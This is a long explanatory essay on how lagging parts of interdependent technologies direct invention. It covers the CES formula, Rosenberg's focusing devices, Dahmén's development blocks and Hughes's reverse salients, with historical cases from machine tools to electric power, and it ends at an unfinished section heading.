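# Technological imbalances, focusing devices and reverse salients: how lagging parts direct invention

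## How one lagging part limits a whole technology

Most technologies consist of interdependent parts, so one lagging part can limit the performance of the whole. Historians and economists have argued for more than half a century over whether lagging parts also direct invention, because engineers can see where an improvement would be worthwhile. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, explained the idea with an example from the social scientists Albert Hirschman and Charles Lindblom. Anyone who assembles a hi-fi system can see that a good amplifier does little for the sound if the loudspeaker is poor, because a poor loudspeaker distorts even a clean signal.

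An amplifier and a loudspeaker form an interdependent technology, meaning a machine, process or system whose parts yield their full benefit only when the others keep pace. When the owner of a poor loudspeaker buys a better amplifier, the loudspeaker becomes the bottleneck, which is the part or input that currently limits the output of the whole. The loudspeaker has not changed, and it limits the system only because the amplifier improved. The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024), in *Bottlenecks*, make the same point about cars. If engine-management software and safety sensors advance quickly while batteries do not, the battery becomes the limit because everything else has improved. An improvement in one part can also make another part work worse. The historian of technology Thomas Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes how advances in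 shipbuilding such as iron hulls and electric motors made the ship's magnetic compass inaccurate.

Engineers can get past a bottleneck by relief, which means improving the lagging part enough that something else becomes the limit, or by bypass, which means changing the design so that the lagging part matters less or isn't needed. The history of the car battery, as Acemoglu and colleagues tell it, includes both. Lead-acid batteries, the best rechargeable kind before the 1970s, held little energy for their size, charged slowly and wore out soon. Lithium-ion batteries, which date from 1973 and which researchers refined in the 1980s, relieved most of that limit and made it practical to mass-produce fully electric cars. The Toyota Prius came earlier, in 1997. Its designers kept a petrol engine as the main drive and used a nickel-metal hydride battery only for extra power and for recovering energy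 in braking. That looks closer to a bypass, since the car worked partly because it relied so little on its battery, though the nickel battery also provided some relief because it was an improvement on lead-acid.

Whether engineers relieved a lagging part or bypassed it can depend on how one describes the part. Vacuum tubes held back computers, telephone lines and amplifiers through the 1950s because they were bulky, fragile and slow, and then the transistor replaced them. Engineers relieved the lagging part if it was "the electronic switch", but bypassed it if it was "the vacuum tube". The history is the same either way, but anyone who counts inventions aimed at a bottleneck has to choose a description, because counting only better vacuum tubes would leave out the transistor.

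### How much a lagging part costs

A lagging part does more harm when other parts cannot stand in for it. A poor loudspeaker ruins a hi-fi system, but a firm with nine fast delivery vans can manage with a slow tenth. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma). John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced it independently in 1932 and 1933, according to *The Elasticity of Substitution*, a page on the history of economic thought from HET Website. σ is the percentage change in the proportions in which a producer combines two inputs when the rate at which one can replace the other, with output unchanged, changes by one per cent. A high σ means that replacement is easy, and a σ of zero means that it is impossible, as with left and right shoes.

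To turn this into numbers, economists commonly use a formula in which σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. It carries the name "constant elasticity of substitution", or CES, and Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, credits four economists, Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow, with making it popular. For a technology with two equally important parts it reads:

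Y = [½A^ρ + ½B^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is the output of the whole, and A and B are the levels of the two parts, in units chosen so that A = B means the parts are in balance. The symbol ρ (rho) is another way of writing σ that makes the algebra shorter. The NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimisation, sets out three special cases. When ρ equals 1, the parts are perfect substitutes and output is their average. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and output depends on the product of A and B. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ falls to 0 and output depends only on the smaller of the two, as a chain's strength depends on its weakest link.

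Suppose an engineer can improve either part by 1 per cent. Improving A raises Y by about A^ρ/(A^ρ + B^ρ) per cent, and improving B raises it by about B^ρ/(A^ρ + B^ρ) per cent. Improving A therefore raises Y by (A/B)^ρ times as much as improving B.

Now let B be four times A, say A = 1 and B = 4, so that A is the laggard.

| σ | ρ | Output Y | Effect on Y of 1% more A | Effect on Y of 1% more B | Laggard's gain relative to leader's |
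|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4 | 1.19 | 0.996% | 0.004% | 256 times |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.60 | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 times |
| 1 | 0 (limit) | 2.00 | 0.50% | 0.50% | equal |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.33% | 0.67% | half |

The gap between the two parts is the same in every row. At σ = 0.5, a gain in the laggard is worth four times a gain in the leader, because (1/4)^(−1) is 4. At σ = 0.2, the exponent is −4 and the advantage rises to 4⁴, or 256. At σ = 2, a gain in the leader is worth more, because its output can replace what the laggard fails to supply.

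Larger improvements make the contrast clearer. At σ = 0.5, doubling the laggard raises output from 1.6 to about 2.67, while doubling the leader raises it only to about 1.78. As long as A stays at 1, no improvement in B can raise output above 2. At σ = 0.2 the ceiling is about 1.19, and output is already within 0.1% of it. At σ = 2 there is no ceiling, and doubling the laggard raises output to 2.91, while doubling the leader raises it to 3.66.

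So being behind is not enough to make a part worth an inventor's time. If value guides inventors, a lagging part attracts effort only when the parts are hard to substitute, which in this formula means a σ below 1. (The threshold sits at 1 because the comparison is between equal percentages. An equal absolute step, such as one more tonne an hour of capacity, is always worth more in the laggard unless the two are perfect substitutes. Percentages are the usual way to reckon technical progress, though, since a new design normally starts from the level of the old one.)

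At σ = 0.5 the laggard's advantage is B/A, so relief that doubles A cuts the advantage from 4 to 2, and the advantage disappears when A reaches 4. If A rises further, B becomes the laggard. A bypass leaves A unchanged but changes the formula, because the new design either gives A a weight below ½ or makes it easier to replace.

In practice, σ has to be estimated from data, and the estimate can change with how the parts are described. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted the CES formula to data from four AI companies to find out whether researchers' labour can replace computing power. Using the same companies and years, they found that the two were easy to substitute when they measured raw computing power, but almost impossible to substitute when they instead counted how many experiments the companies could run at close to the size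 of their largest models.

Economists who study growth use the phrase "weak links" for much the same thing on the scale of an economy. Jones and Tonetti define it as an elasticity of substitution among tasks of less than one. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues that also uses the formula, the quality of an industry's inputs governs how often that industry innovates, so a lagging supplier slows the arrival of new products as well as the output of existing ones. The condition in the table applies to all of these cases, in that the scarce input dominates only where the plentiful one is a poor substitute for it.

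### Value, effort and success

The arithmetic shows whether the lagging part is worth improving, but not whether inventors will work on it or whether they will succeed. Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from people who have evidence on one of these three matters and draw conclusions about another.

- Is the lagging part worth improving?
- Does inventive effort go there?
- Does that effort succeed?

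The formula's most obvious omission is cost. Suppose a gain in the laggard is worth four times a gain in the leader. If a 1 per cent improvement in the laggard costs five times as much as the same improvement in the leader, a sensible firm works on the leader and accepts the imbalance. At σ = 0.2, the laggard would have to be more than 256 times as expensive to improve before the firm made that choice. But some problems have no solution at any price a firm could pay, and for those the ratio hardly matters.

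Baldwin (2014), in *Bottlenecks, Modules and Dynamic Architectural Capabilities*, argues that firms both create and capture value at the bottlenecks of a large technical system. That would give firms a strong reason to work on them. But when different firms make different parts, the firm that creates the value may not be the one that captures it. A loudspeaker maker that expects the amplifier company to get most of the benefit from a better loudspeaker has less reason to invest than the value to the listener would suggest.

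An imbalance can direct invention only if somebody notices it. Rosenberg observed that industrial countries solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve, and that these come from the problems people happen to formulate and pursue. A firm always wants to cut costs, but that goal is too general to guide an engineer's work. Rosenberg used the term "focusing device" for anything that turns the general goal into a search on one specific problem, and an imbalance between parts was his leading example. Whether and how often imbalances do this depends on how inventors behave, and can't be inferred from the size of σ.

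A lagging part can attract skilled effort and still not be fixed. Sixteenth-century armourers had strong reasons to catch up with firearms and worked ingeniously at it, but they failed because armour that gave significant protection had become too heavy to wear. Rosenberg, who mentions the case in a footnote, said the solutions to his main examples lay "within the capacity of society at the time". Histories of technology mostly record problems that somebody solved, so a collection of bottlenecks followed by inventions will make solutions look more dependable than they were. Judging how often need leads to a solution also requires looking at lagging parts that capable people worked on for decades with little success.

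### Four positions

The literature contains four views on what directs invention. Rosenberg held that the imbalances in complex machinery are so obvious that engineers are drawn to work on whatever constrains them most. Hughes extended the idea to large technical systems, which are networks of equipment, organisations and rules, such as an electricity supply. He used the term "reverse salient", after a backward bulge in a battle line, for any technical or social part that has fallen behind and holds the system back. On the price view, which goes back to Hicks, inventors respond to expected profit and need no visible imbalance to guide them. They economise on whatever has become expensive and favour whatever has a large market. Critics of all three views answer that people badly needed many things for centuries before anyone could supply them, so need does not explain when an invention arrives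 or whether it arrives at all.

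## Rosenberg: interdependent machines show inventors where to look

By the 1960s many economists had given up the usual explanation of why inventions save one input rather than another, and Rosenberg wrote his 1969 paper to offer another. Hicks had given the usual explanation in 1932: when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Capital had grown faster than labour in Europe for several centuries, so he thought it natural that most inventions there saved labour. William Fellner, W. E. G. Salter and Paul Samuelson objected that this does not follow for a firm in a competitive market. Salter argued that such a firm wants to reduce its total costs, so when wages rise it welcomes any saving, whether in labour or in capital.

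Suppose a mill spends £60 a week on wages and £40 on machinery. An invention that saves £5 of wages adds as much to profit as one that saves £5 of machinery, even after wages have risen by half. According to the theory, a competitive firm in equilibrium also pays each input the value of what its last unit contributes, so no input is "dear" or "cheap" compared with what it brings in. Higher wages may well lead the mill to switch to a technique it already knows, with more machines and fewer workers, but this is substitution, which Hicks's critics accused him of mistaking for invention.

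This objection has a gap. If the wage bill rises from £60 to £90, the value of a 10 per cent saving in labour rises from £6 to £9, while a 10 per cent saving in machinery is still worth £4. An inventor who expects similar percentage savings on both sides therefore has more reason to work on saving labour once wages have risen. Rosenberg did not pursue this. He found the objection disquieting because economic historians had long relied on input prices, and because nineteenth-century inventors and employers had so often cited them to explain their own work. He proposed to step outside the purely competitive model and look at what had pushed firms to search in particular directions.

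Rosenberg kept the profit motive but used it to explain less, because a motive that is always present cannot account for the order or timing of inventions. No firm can search in every direction. Most managers need results fairly soon and with the plant they already have, so they begin with their current operations and work on whatever constrains them most. Rosenberg connected this with "Gresham's Law of planning", a term the organisation researchers James March and Herbert Simon used for the tendency of daily routine to drive out planning. A historian therefore has to find what made one problem stand out from the routine. Rosenberg found that imbalances between machines, conflicts with workers and interruptions of supply had done this, and he suggested that accidents might have too.

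### Imbalances between machines

Bicycles became a craze in the early 1890s, and manufacturers had trouble machining the wheel hubs. They turned to forming tools, whose cutting edge has the shape of the finished surface. Metalworkers had previously used these tools only on soft metals, such as for the caps of salt and pepper boxes, but bicycle makers applied them to hardened metal. They could then shape the outside of a hub faster than ordinary drills could bore the inside, so the slower drilling kept them from getting the full benefit of the forming tool. They restored the balance with the oil-tube drill, which carries oil to its point through a channel. The oil cools and lubricates the cutting edges and helps clear away the chips, so the drill can work faster.

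This is about the simplest form of what Rosenberg calls a technical imbalance, a mismatch in capacity between interdependent parts. He notes that neither tool came from the bicycle industry and that gunmakers had already used the oil-tube drill to bore barrels, so the case is a weaker example of invention than it looks. The hub makers knew what to look for because of the imbalance, and they found it because another trade had earlier had a similar problem. Their contribution was to put both tools to a new use, from which they spread widely through industry.

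High-speed steel set off a much larger change. Frederick W. Taylor and his associates developed this alloy of steel with tungsten, vanadium and chromium, and showed it at the Paris Exposition of 1900. Older tool steels kept their hardness only up to about 350 °F (175 °C). The new steel showed no appreciable softening up to about 1,100 °F (590 °C), so tools made from it could keep cutting at much higher temperatures. The lathe in Paris made heavy cuts through hard material at 80 to 100 feet a minute, compared with a previous maximum of 18 to 22.

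Existing machine tools could not take advantage of the new steel, because their frames couldn't withstand the strain and their drives couldn't supply the speed. Rosenberg describes a machine tool as having four interdependent parts: the cutting tool, the frame that carries the tool and the work, the transmission that moves them, and the controls. The steel improved the cutting tool, and over the following decade engineers redesigned everything else. They made beds and slides heavier, feed mechanisms stronger and driving belts wider. The legs of big lathes grew shorter and finally disappeared, so that the beds rested on the floor. A harder cutting edge cannot make up for a frame that shakes, so the elasticity of substitution between the two must have been low.

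The cutting tool could also be the part that lagged. At the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company, A. L. De Leeuw found that milling cutters failed long before the machines driving them reached full power, and the company designed a new cutter that removed 50 per cent more metal for each horsepower. Rosenberg called such chains of corrections "compulsive sequences", because a firm can't fully exploit one improvement until somebody has made another. Historians of the English cotton industry had long described spinning and weaving this way. "Compulsive" is a strong word, because a hub maker could have kept using slow drills and a forming tool that stood idle part of the day, and would have lost money but stayed in business.

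Early steelmakers using Henry Bessemer's process blew air through molten iron in a vessel called a converter, and the heat wore out the bottom after one to three batches. They then had to let the converter cool until a man could climb in and repair the lining, while a good deal of expensive auxiliary equipment sat idle. Alexander Holley solved this problem with a removable bottom, so steelmakers no longer had to wait for the converter to cool.

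Engineers who set out to correct an imbalance often went further than they needed to. The new steel called for a wider range of speeds than older machines could conveniently provide with their cone pulleys, which were driven by belts. Designers replaced the pulleys with gears that the operator could change by shifting a lever, which was useful whatever the tool was made of. Rosenberg called this "over-shooting". He argued that a stimulus has to be large enough for somebody to notice it, but the size of the discovery need not depend on the size of the stimulus. Artificial abrasives, for example, turned the grinding machine from a device for finishing parts into one for heavy production, and for a time it was the only machine that could precisely shape the strong, light alloy steels used in cars. If overshooting is common, imbalances may explain where engineers began to look but much less of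 what they found.

### Strikes

Rosenberg thought that strikes had affected employers in much the same way. In 1825 Manchester's mule-spinners, the skilled and independent men who ran the cotton industry's spinning machines, went on strike. A delegation of manufacturers asked the engineer Richard Roberts for help, and he invented the self-acting mule. William Fairbairn described a similar case of his own. His boiler-makers stopped work when he was busy with orders, so he decided to do their work by machine. With an employee's help he devised a riveting machine, which he patented in 1837. Two men and a boy could now fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed in a twelve-hour day. Counting the boys as workers, that is sixteen times as many rivets per hour of labour.

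The wage bill alone cannot explain why Fairbairn built his machine when he did. Rosenberg suggested that the disruption strikes caused may have mattered even more than the level of wages. In decision theory, an employer would weigh a possible strike by its probability, but the rarity of strikes is little comfort to an employer who faces one next week and whose firm may not survive it.

Karl Marx and Samuel Smiles, the admiring biographer of engineers, had opposite sympathies, but both thought that strikes had stimulated invention. Marx thought one could fill a history with the inventions since 1830 that had served as weapons against working-class revolts. Smiles, however, also wrote that manufacturers would not adopt many of the new machines, including the self-acting mule, until strikes compelled them to. He was describing the adoption of machines that had already been invented. The British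 government also responded to its labour troubles by adopting existing machines. Its supply of firearms almost completely broke down just before the Crimean War, and it wanted to stop depending on a small number of skilled gunmakers. The commission it sent to the United States bought large quantities of American gunmaking machinery. Roberts and Fairbairn are better evidence that conflict directs invention, because each began work on a specific machine after a specific dispute.

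### Blockades and regulations

A firm that loses its usual source of supply also has a definite problem to solve. The Napoleonic Wars cut French industry off from Spanish barilla, a plant whose ash contains soda, which it had used as a source of alkali. France then took an early commercial lead in synthetic alkali with the Leblanc process, which makes soda from common salt. In the First World War, the British blockade deprived Germany of Chilean nitrates, and German chemists perfected a way to fix nitrogen from the air. Rosenberg also cites the "cotton famine" in British textiles during the American Civil War and the American synthetic rubber industry of the Second World War.

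In these cases the people looking for a substitute had the advantage of an existing market. Anyone who could make alkali in wartime France, for example, already had customers. Most innovators do not know how large the market for a new product will be, and this deters many of them.

These cases, however, do the least to distinguish Rosenberg's view from Hicks's. A blockade raises the price of whatever it keeps out, so a theory in which inventors follow prices also predicts a search for substitutes. Rosenberg acknowledged that prices rose sharply. In *Apresentação*, his introduction to a reprint of the paper in a Brazilian journal, Pelaez (2012) interprets Rosenberg as arguing that prices may be an effect of such constraints rather than the cause of technical change. Blockades fit this interpretation because supply stops before the price rises. But a firm that then looks for a substitute could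 be responding to either the shortage or the higher price. The bicycle hub is a better test, because the imbalance was visible on the workshop floor whether or not any input price had changed.

Laws and regulations can have a similar effect. In the 1840s the Admiralty restricted the form and size of a railway bridge over the Menai Straits, in Wales, so that ships could still pass beneath it. The engineers invented a new kind of bridge, with trains running through iron tubes, and learned a great deal about the strength of iron plates, beams and girders while designing it. Other engineers soon used that knowledge in cranes, ships, multi-storey buildings and steam engines, so this too was a case of overshooting. James Watt faced a legal obstacle when he wanted his steam engine to turn a wheel. A crank was the obvious mechanism and worked perfectly well, but he feared that another man's patent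 might cover it, so he bypassed it by devising the "sun and planet" gear.

Rosenberg saw that he was close to claiming that "new constraints are good for you", which he called nonsense. He compared it to saying that heart attacks prolong life, which they occasionally do if the patient survives the first one and heeds the warning. He argued only that new constraints have sometimes proved beneficial. He thought that predicting when they will be beneficial would require understanding creativity and society much better than anyone did.

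### Accidents and other threats

Rosenberg discussed accidents only briefly and said they deserved more study. Alfred Nobel's invention of dynamite, a comparatively safe explosive, owed much to the tendency of nitroglycerin shipments to explode on trains and at sea. The designers of the Forth bridge drew on what engineers had learned from the collapse of the Tay railway bridge in 1879. After fires at sea, inventors rushed to apply for patents on devices that would "purportedly", in Rosenberg's word, prevent another. This shows that disasters attract inventors, but not whether their devices worked.

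Strikes, blockades and accidents threaten something a firm already has. Rosenberg thought such threats might focus attention more powerfully than a vague prospect of improvement does. He offered no test of this, but pointed to models of the firm in which managers look for new techniques only when profit falls below the minimum they will accept. High-speed steel fits the idea badly, because nobody's existing machine became any worse in 1900. Rosenberg accommodated such cases by counting the prospect of missing a marvellous opportunity as unbearable too. This weakens the idea, because almost any incentive can then count as a threat.

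### When the need is plain and nothing comes of it

A problem can be obvious long before anyone can solve it. Watt knew that his engine needed a cylinder with an accurate bore, but he had to search for a long time to get one. For his first engine he made do with a tin cylinder hammered into shape against a block of hardwood, and he stuffed the gaps round the piston with felt, paper and oiled rags. The steam engine became commercially viable only when John Wilkinson's boring mill could produce the cylinders.

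The people who need a solution often lack the skill to find it, and Rosenberg used this to explain why imbalances had mattered less in farming than in industry. In a factory, the people who meet a technical problem often include somebody who can solve it. A farmer has neither the training nor the experience to devise solutions to the problems he sees. Many agricultural problems had to wait for specialised colleges and for experts in genetics and soil chemistry. Rosenberg allowed an exception for reaping wheat, because the crop spoils unless the farmer can cut it within a few days, and this pressing need did lead to machines. The exception suggests that farming itself was not the obstacle, since cutting wheat is a mechanical problem and the nineteenth century had plenty of mechanics.

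Armourers lost to firearms even though they were skilled and soldiers badly wanted protection. Rosenberg mentions a suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 that weighed over 100 pounds without its leg pieces. By the middle of the seventeenth century, infantrymen commonly wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin. An observer around 1590 who knew only about the demand for armour and the armourers' skill could not have predicted this change.

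Rosenberg said at the outset that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. In nearly all his cases the search succeeded, and he did not count the imbalances that firms put up with or the inventions that began without one. His list of focusing devices is also very broad and includes strikes, wars, patents, shipping regulations and explosions, so a historian can nearly always find one near the start of an invention afterwards. To test the claim, somebody would have to identify the lagging part first and then see whether inventors worked on it. Machine tools come closest to allowing such a test, because anyone who knew how fast the new steel could cut and how strong the old lathes were could have said in 1900 which parts needed work.

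### Hirschman and Dahmén

Rosenberg took the term "inducement mechanism", which appears in his subtitle, from Albert Hirschman's *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958). Hirschman argued that poor countries suffer less from a lack of resources than from a lack of pressures that make people decide to use them, and that a shortage or an imbalance can supply the pressure. He called an industry's demand for its suppliers' products "backward linkage", a term Rosenberg applied to cases such as Watt's demand for accurate cylinders. Hirschman was thinking mainly of governments and investors. In a later book, for example, he observed that a bad drought usually prompted the Brazilian government to make a new effort in the country's Northeast. Rosenberg applied the same reasoning to engineers, who are much more likely to fail because they have to find something new as well as decide to act.

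The Swedish economist Erik Dahmén had arrived at a similar idea about two decades earlier, though Rosenberg does not cite him. Dahmén's 1950 dissertation was in Swedish with an English summary, and a full translation appeared only in 1970. Carlsson and Henriksson (1991) collected the main texts in English in *Development Blocks and Industrial Transformation*. A "development block" is a sequence of complementary advances, none of which is fully profitable until the others are in place. While one is missing, the block has a "structural tension". Firms that have invested in the early stages earn little, and whoever supplies the missing stage can expect to do well. Dahmén called supplying it "gap filling", and he too observed that a solution can overshoot and create the next tension.

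Dahmén's example from Swedish steel shows how his idea differs from Rosenberg's. In the 1870s the techniques for converting pig iron into steel were ahead of those for smelting it, and steelmakers could not get enough pig iron at a price that made the new processes profitable. Ironmasters looked for better blast furnaces and found them. This much resembles a case from Rosenberg's paper. But Sweden exported hardly any iron except bar iron and wrought steel, and the new Bessemer process was poorly suited to making bars. To grow much, the industry also had to develop other steel products and find buyers for them. Dahmén therefore counted markets as parts of the block, and elsewhere he included finance, railways and the river channels that carried timber to the sawmills.

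Dahmén also distinguished tensions that persist because nobody knows how to remove them from those that persist because the work takes time, or because vested interests or regulations block it. Only the first kind requires an invention. A railway that has electrified its main line but not its branches, for example, needs money and a few more years. The distinction is useful because evidence that firms invest in lagging parts is easy to mistake for evidence that they invent there.

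Rosenberg's engineers respond to an imbalance that has already appeared. Dahmén described this pattern too, but also entrepreneurs who foresaw a whole block and organised the missing parts themselves, sometimes with a banker to coordinate the investments. In such cases the lagging part may get attention before it has held anything up, and a historian who looks only for bottlenecks that people complained about will miss it.

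Taalbi (2015), in *Development Blocks in Innovation Networks*, tried to study development blocks systematically. His database covers more than 4,000 innovations that Swedish manufacturers brought to market between 1970 and 2007, as reported in 15 trade journals. He classed an innovation as a response to a problem only if an article explicitly described it as an attempt to overcome one, and as a response to an opportunity if an article named a technology that had made it possible. He then mapped which industries supplied innovations to which others and found ten groups of closely linked industries. Both imbalances and new technological opportunities had prompted innovation in these groups. Because the articles describe particular products, they are better evidence of motive than the fact that an invention proved useful. Like Rosenberg's cases, though, they mostly concern products that reached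 the market, and would seldom cover a firm that worked on an imbalance and failed. According to *Technological systems and development blocks* (2022), a survey of the subject, an imbalance that no innovation removes can hold up a technology for decades.

### Rosenberg's later work

The 1969 paper is mostly about single plants and single machines. Ten years later, in an essay on technological interdependence in the American economy, Rosenberg extended the argument to relations between industries. He argued that an invention often yields little until complementary inventions exist, so productivity grows through clusters of improvements, many of which would matter little alone. The part holding back a new technology may therefore belong to an industry whose engineers have never heard of that technology. The engineer who built a stronger lathe for high-speed steel could see both the tool and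 the frame, but someone in a distant industry may have the skill to remove a bottleneck and not know it exists.

In the same year Rosenberg and David Mowery criticised studies that attributed innovations to market demand. Rosenberg also came to put more weight on failure. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, he emphasised that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail, and he traced this to uncertainties at the heart of how people devise new technologies. An imbalance can remove the uncertainty about which problem to work on, but the engineer still doesn't know whether the problem has a solution, what the solution will cost, or whether a rival will have made the whole machine obsolete by the time it is ready.

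## Hughes: reverse salients in large technical systems

Thomas Hughes studied inventors and managers who looked for the bottlenecks in a whole system. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* (2025), which reprints a 1985 interview, he pointed out that Thomas Edison invented a whole system for providing light, including the lamp. In lighting, mining and telegraphy, Edison looked for the weak part of the system and tried to fix it by invention. Hughes earned an engineering degree before he became a historian, and he traced his approach to electrical circuits, in which all the components affect one another at once. He thought many historians instead pictured technology as a row of gears, each turning the next.

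Hughes listed the parts of one large technical system, electric power, as ranging from turbines, dynamos and high-voltage grids to investment banks, regulators, university engineering departments and public opinion. A system extends as far as the control of the people who run it, and its environment is whatever influences it from outside. Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, notes that in Hughes's account growing systems tend to absorb parts of their environment and so remove sources of uncertainty. In *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of *American Genesis*, Hughes described Henry Ford's production system as including mines, railways and blast furnaces as well as the assembly line.

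Hughes divided the history of a system into phases, though he said they overlap and sometimes backtrack. TU Delft's *TDSI L3 Systems Approach* (2010), a set of lecture slides, reduces them to invention, transfer, growth and momentum. Inventor-entrepreneurs lead the invention phase. Organisers and financiers then transfer the system to other places, where a part that worked well at home may fail. For example, American engineers in India insisted on their usual insulation for electrical lines despite Indian warnings that insects and other natural forces would destroy it, and it failed. During growth, some parts fall behind the others and become reverse salients.

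Hughes compared the momentum of a large, established system to that of a moving body with mass, velocity and direction. Much of the mass comes from people and organisations with a stake in the system, such as companies that own the equipment and engineers who trained on it. They can still change the system's course, but they have reasons not to. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting later added the three phases named in the title to describe what happens to mature systems.

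### Why "reverse salient"

Hughes described the idea in his 1971 biography of the inventor Elmer Sperry, before he used the term "reverse salient". He wrote that Sperry looked for "critical problems" that were holding back a technology or an industry and that Sperry thought he could solve by invention. Shields found that Hughes first wrote of reverse salients in 1976, in a paper on high-voltage transmission. The reverse salient in that paper was the loss of power between the lines as engineers raised the voltage. Three engineers, at Westinghouse, General Electric and Cornell, worked on the problem independently and eventually eliminated the loss.

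Hughes explained the metaphor in *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electrification in the United States, Britain and Germany. A salient is a part of a battle line that bulges towards the enemy. One of Hughes's college teachers had used "reverse salient" for a deep German penetration of the French line at Verdun in the First World War. The French then concentrated on correcting it. Military historians hardly use the term. When Shields searched for it online, all of the hundreds of results led to Hughes.

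It isn't clear which army Verdun was a problem for. In the interview, the French are anxious to straighten their line, but Shields reports that the 1983 book mentions a German fixation on Verdun. A dent in one army's line is a bulge in the other's, so whether it counts as a setback depends on which army is trying to advance. Similarly, part of a technical system lags only in relation to what somebody wants the system to do.

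Hughes preferred "reverse salient" to "bottleneck", which he called "too rigid, too simple". A bottleneck is a symmetrical narrowing in a fixed place, but a front is uneven along its whole length and keeps moving. He also rejected "disequilibrium", which is close to Rosenberg's imbalance, because it suggested a tidy problem in physics and he wanted a term that allowed for people, institutions and accidents. Spinuzzi's *Reading :: Networks of Power* (2004) quotes him as writing that a reverse salient usually results from "accidents and confluences" that managers do not foresee or cannot quickly counter.

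Bottlenecks and reverse salients also differ in practice, because every system has a bottleneck but has a reverse salient only if somebody wants more than the bottleneck allows. Suppose a power station could supply 10 megawatts, the cable to a town can carry 5, and the town uses 3. The cable is the bottleneck, and it becomes a reverse salient when the company decides to serve the next town as well.

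### From a lagging part to a critical problem

Hughes called the people who create and expand such systems "system builders". Inventors such as Edison often play this role early on, while engineers, managers and financiers become more important as the system grows. A system builder begins by surveying the whole system, because a part can be behind only in comparison with other parts. Hughes remarked that anyone who looked at Verdun through a microscope would not see what was wrong. The builder then identifies the part that keeps the system from its goal, restates its lag as one or more critical problems, each definite enough for an engineer to attempt, and assigns suitable people to them.

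In Edison's lighting system, the filament, the thin thread that glows inside a lamp, did not last long enough. Hughes said that nobody could develop the system as a whole until someone dealt with this problem. The reverse salient is that the lamps keep failing. It becomes a critical problem when someone restates it as a question, such as which material can glow for hundreds of hours without burning or breaking. A laboratory can then test one material after another. The restated problem directs invention as Rosenberg's focusing device does, except that a system builder produces it deliberately.

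Customers can also notice the lagging part. Hughes mentioned buyers of Apple's then-new Macintosh who felt they had a fine machine but could not make full use of it without suitable software. Apple had developed the computer ahead of the programs available for it, so, as with the bicycle hub, progress in one part had created a shortage in another. But the missing programs probably required programming time more than invention, so the case is closer to Dahmén's tensions that persist because the work takes time.

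Hughes developed a more general model from the case of the ship's compass, which iron hulls and electric motors had made unreliable. Better guns made compass errors more serious, because errors in aim mattered more at longer range. Sperry and several other inventors, funded by the naval arms race, had introduced the gyrocompass by the eve of the First World War. It depends on the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetic fields. Hughes concluded that the side effects of improvements keep inventors busy for as long as the improvements continue. Once a system reaches equilibrium, he wrote, the opportunities for invention disappear. If he was right, inventors should be busiest in systems that are changing quickly.

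Hughes defined the reverse salient mainly through examples, and Shields drew four conditions from them:

- The system is actively expanding.
- People capable of fixing the problem can see it.
- The problem blocks an important goal, and nobody can get round it without giving up that goal.
- The problem is particular to the system. A national shortage of capital would not count, because it would hold back every system equally.

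These conditions make the concept clearer but also harder to test. If a lag that capable people cannot see does not count as a reverse salient, then reverse salients will seem to attract attention more reliably than lagging parts in general. The condition that the problem cannot be avoided likewise excludes cases where a bypass reaches the same goal. A fair test would have to identify the lagging part without first asking whether anybody noticed it or could avoid it.

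Hughes also changed his mind about how "critical problem" and "reverse salient" relate. In 1976 he treated "critical problem" as an earlier name for the reverse salient, but by 1983 he held that one reverse salient could give rise to a series of critical problems. Shields recommends using "critical problem" for technical obstacles and "reverse salient" for the larger mixture of technical and social ones. Ann Fitzpatrick, who studied the development of thermonuclear weapons at Los Alamos, used only "critical problem" because she was writing about a single laboratory, and "reverse salient" implied that something was holding back an entire system.

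### Conservative and radical inventions

Hughes calls an invention conservative if it improves or expands an existing system, and radical if it starts a new one. Conservative inventions typically correct reverse salients. Many of General Motors' inventors did this kind of work, adjusting a car whose general design had long been settled. Several inventors often reach a solution at about the same time because they are all looking at the same obstacle. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, a summary of *Networks of Power*, this happened frequently with generators, transformers, lamps and motors. One would expect simultaneous invention if lagging parts direct invention, but also if a recent advance in knowledge had put the solution within everybody's reach, so it can't be used to choose between the two explanations.

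In his 1987 essay *The Evolution of Large Technological Systems*, summarised in Fandom's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, Hughes argued that when nobody can correct a reverse salient within the existing system, the problem becomes a radical one, and its solution may bring a new and competing system. His main example was the high cost of distributing direct current over long distances, which led to alternating current. The lagging part still directs invention in such cases, but the old system's builders may lose by it.

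That helps to explain why large organisations rarely support radical inventions, which can make the skills of workers, engineers and managers obsolete and wipe out investments. Hughes had a friend, a major inventor, whose employer encouraged him to leave and paid for him to set up his own workshop so that he could escape the company's momentum. Sperry seldom found an established manufacturer willing to drop a product line for something unrelated, and he often had to start a company to make and sell his inventions. Radical inventions also fail more often, which gave employers some reason to be cautious.

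It can be hard to say whether an invention is radical or conservative, because the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Hughes called Sperry's inventive work radical, yet the gyrocompass corrected a reverse salient in the ship, which makes it conservative by Hughes's own definition. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a shipowner could fit a gyrocompass and keep the rest of the ship, but a maker of magnetic compasses faced a rival that worked on a different principle.

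Hughes wrote in 1983 that electrical systems gained momentum because reverse salients kept appearing and critical problems kept being solved. Shields thinks this holds only if the rest of the system is still expanding when the solution arrives. A company may have lost its competitive advantage by then, and a radical solution may transfer the momentum to a rival.

### When the lagging part is a law or an institution

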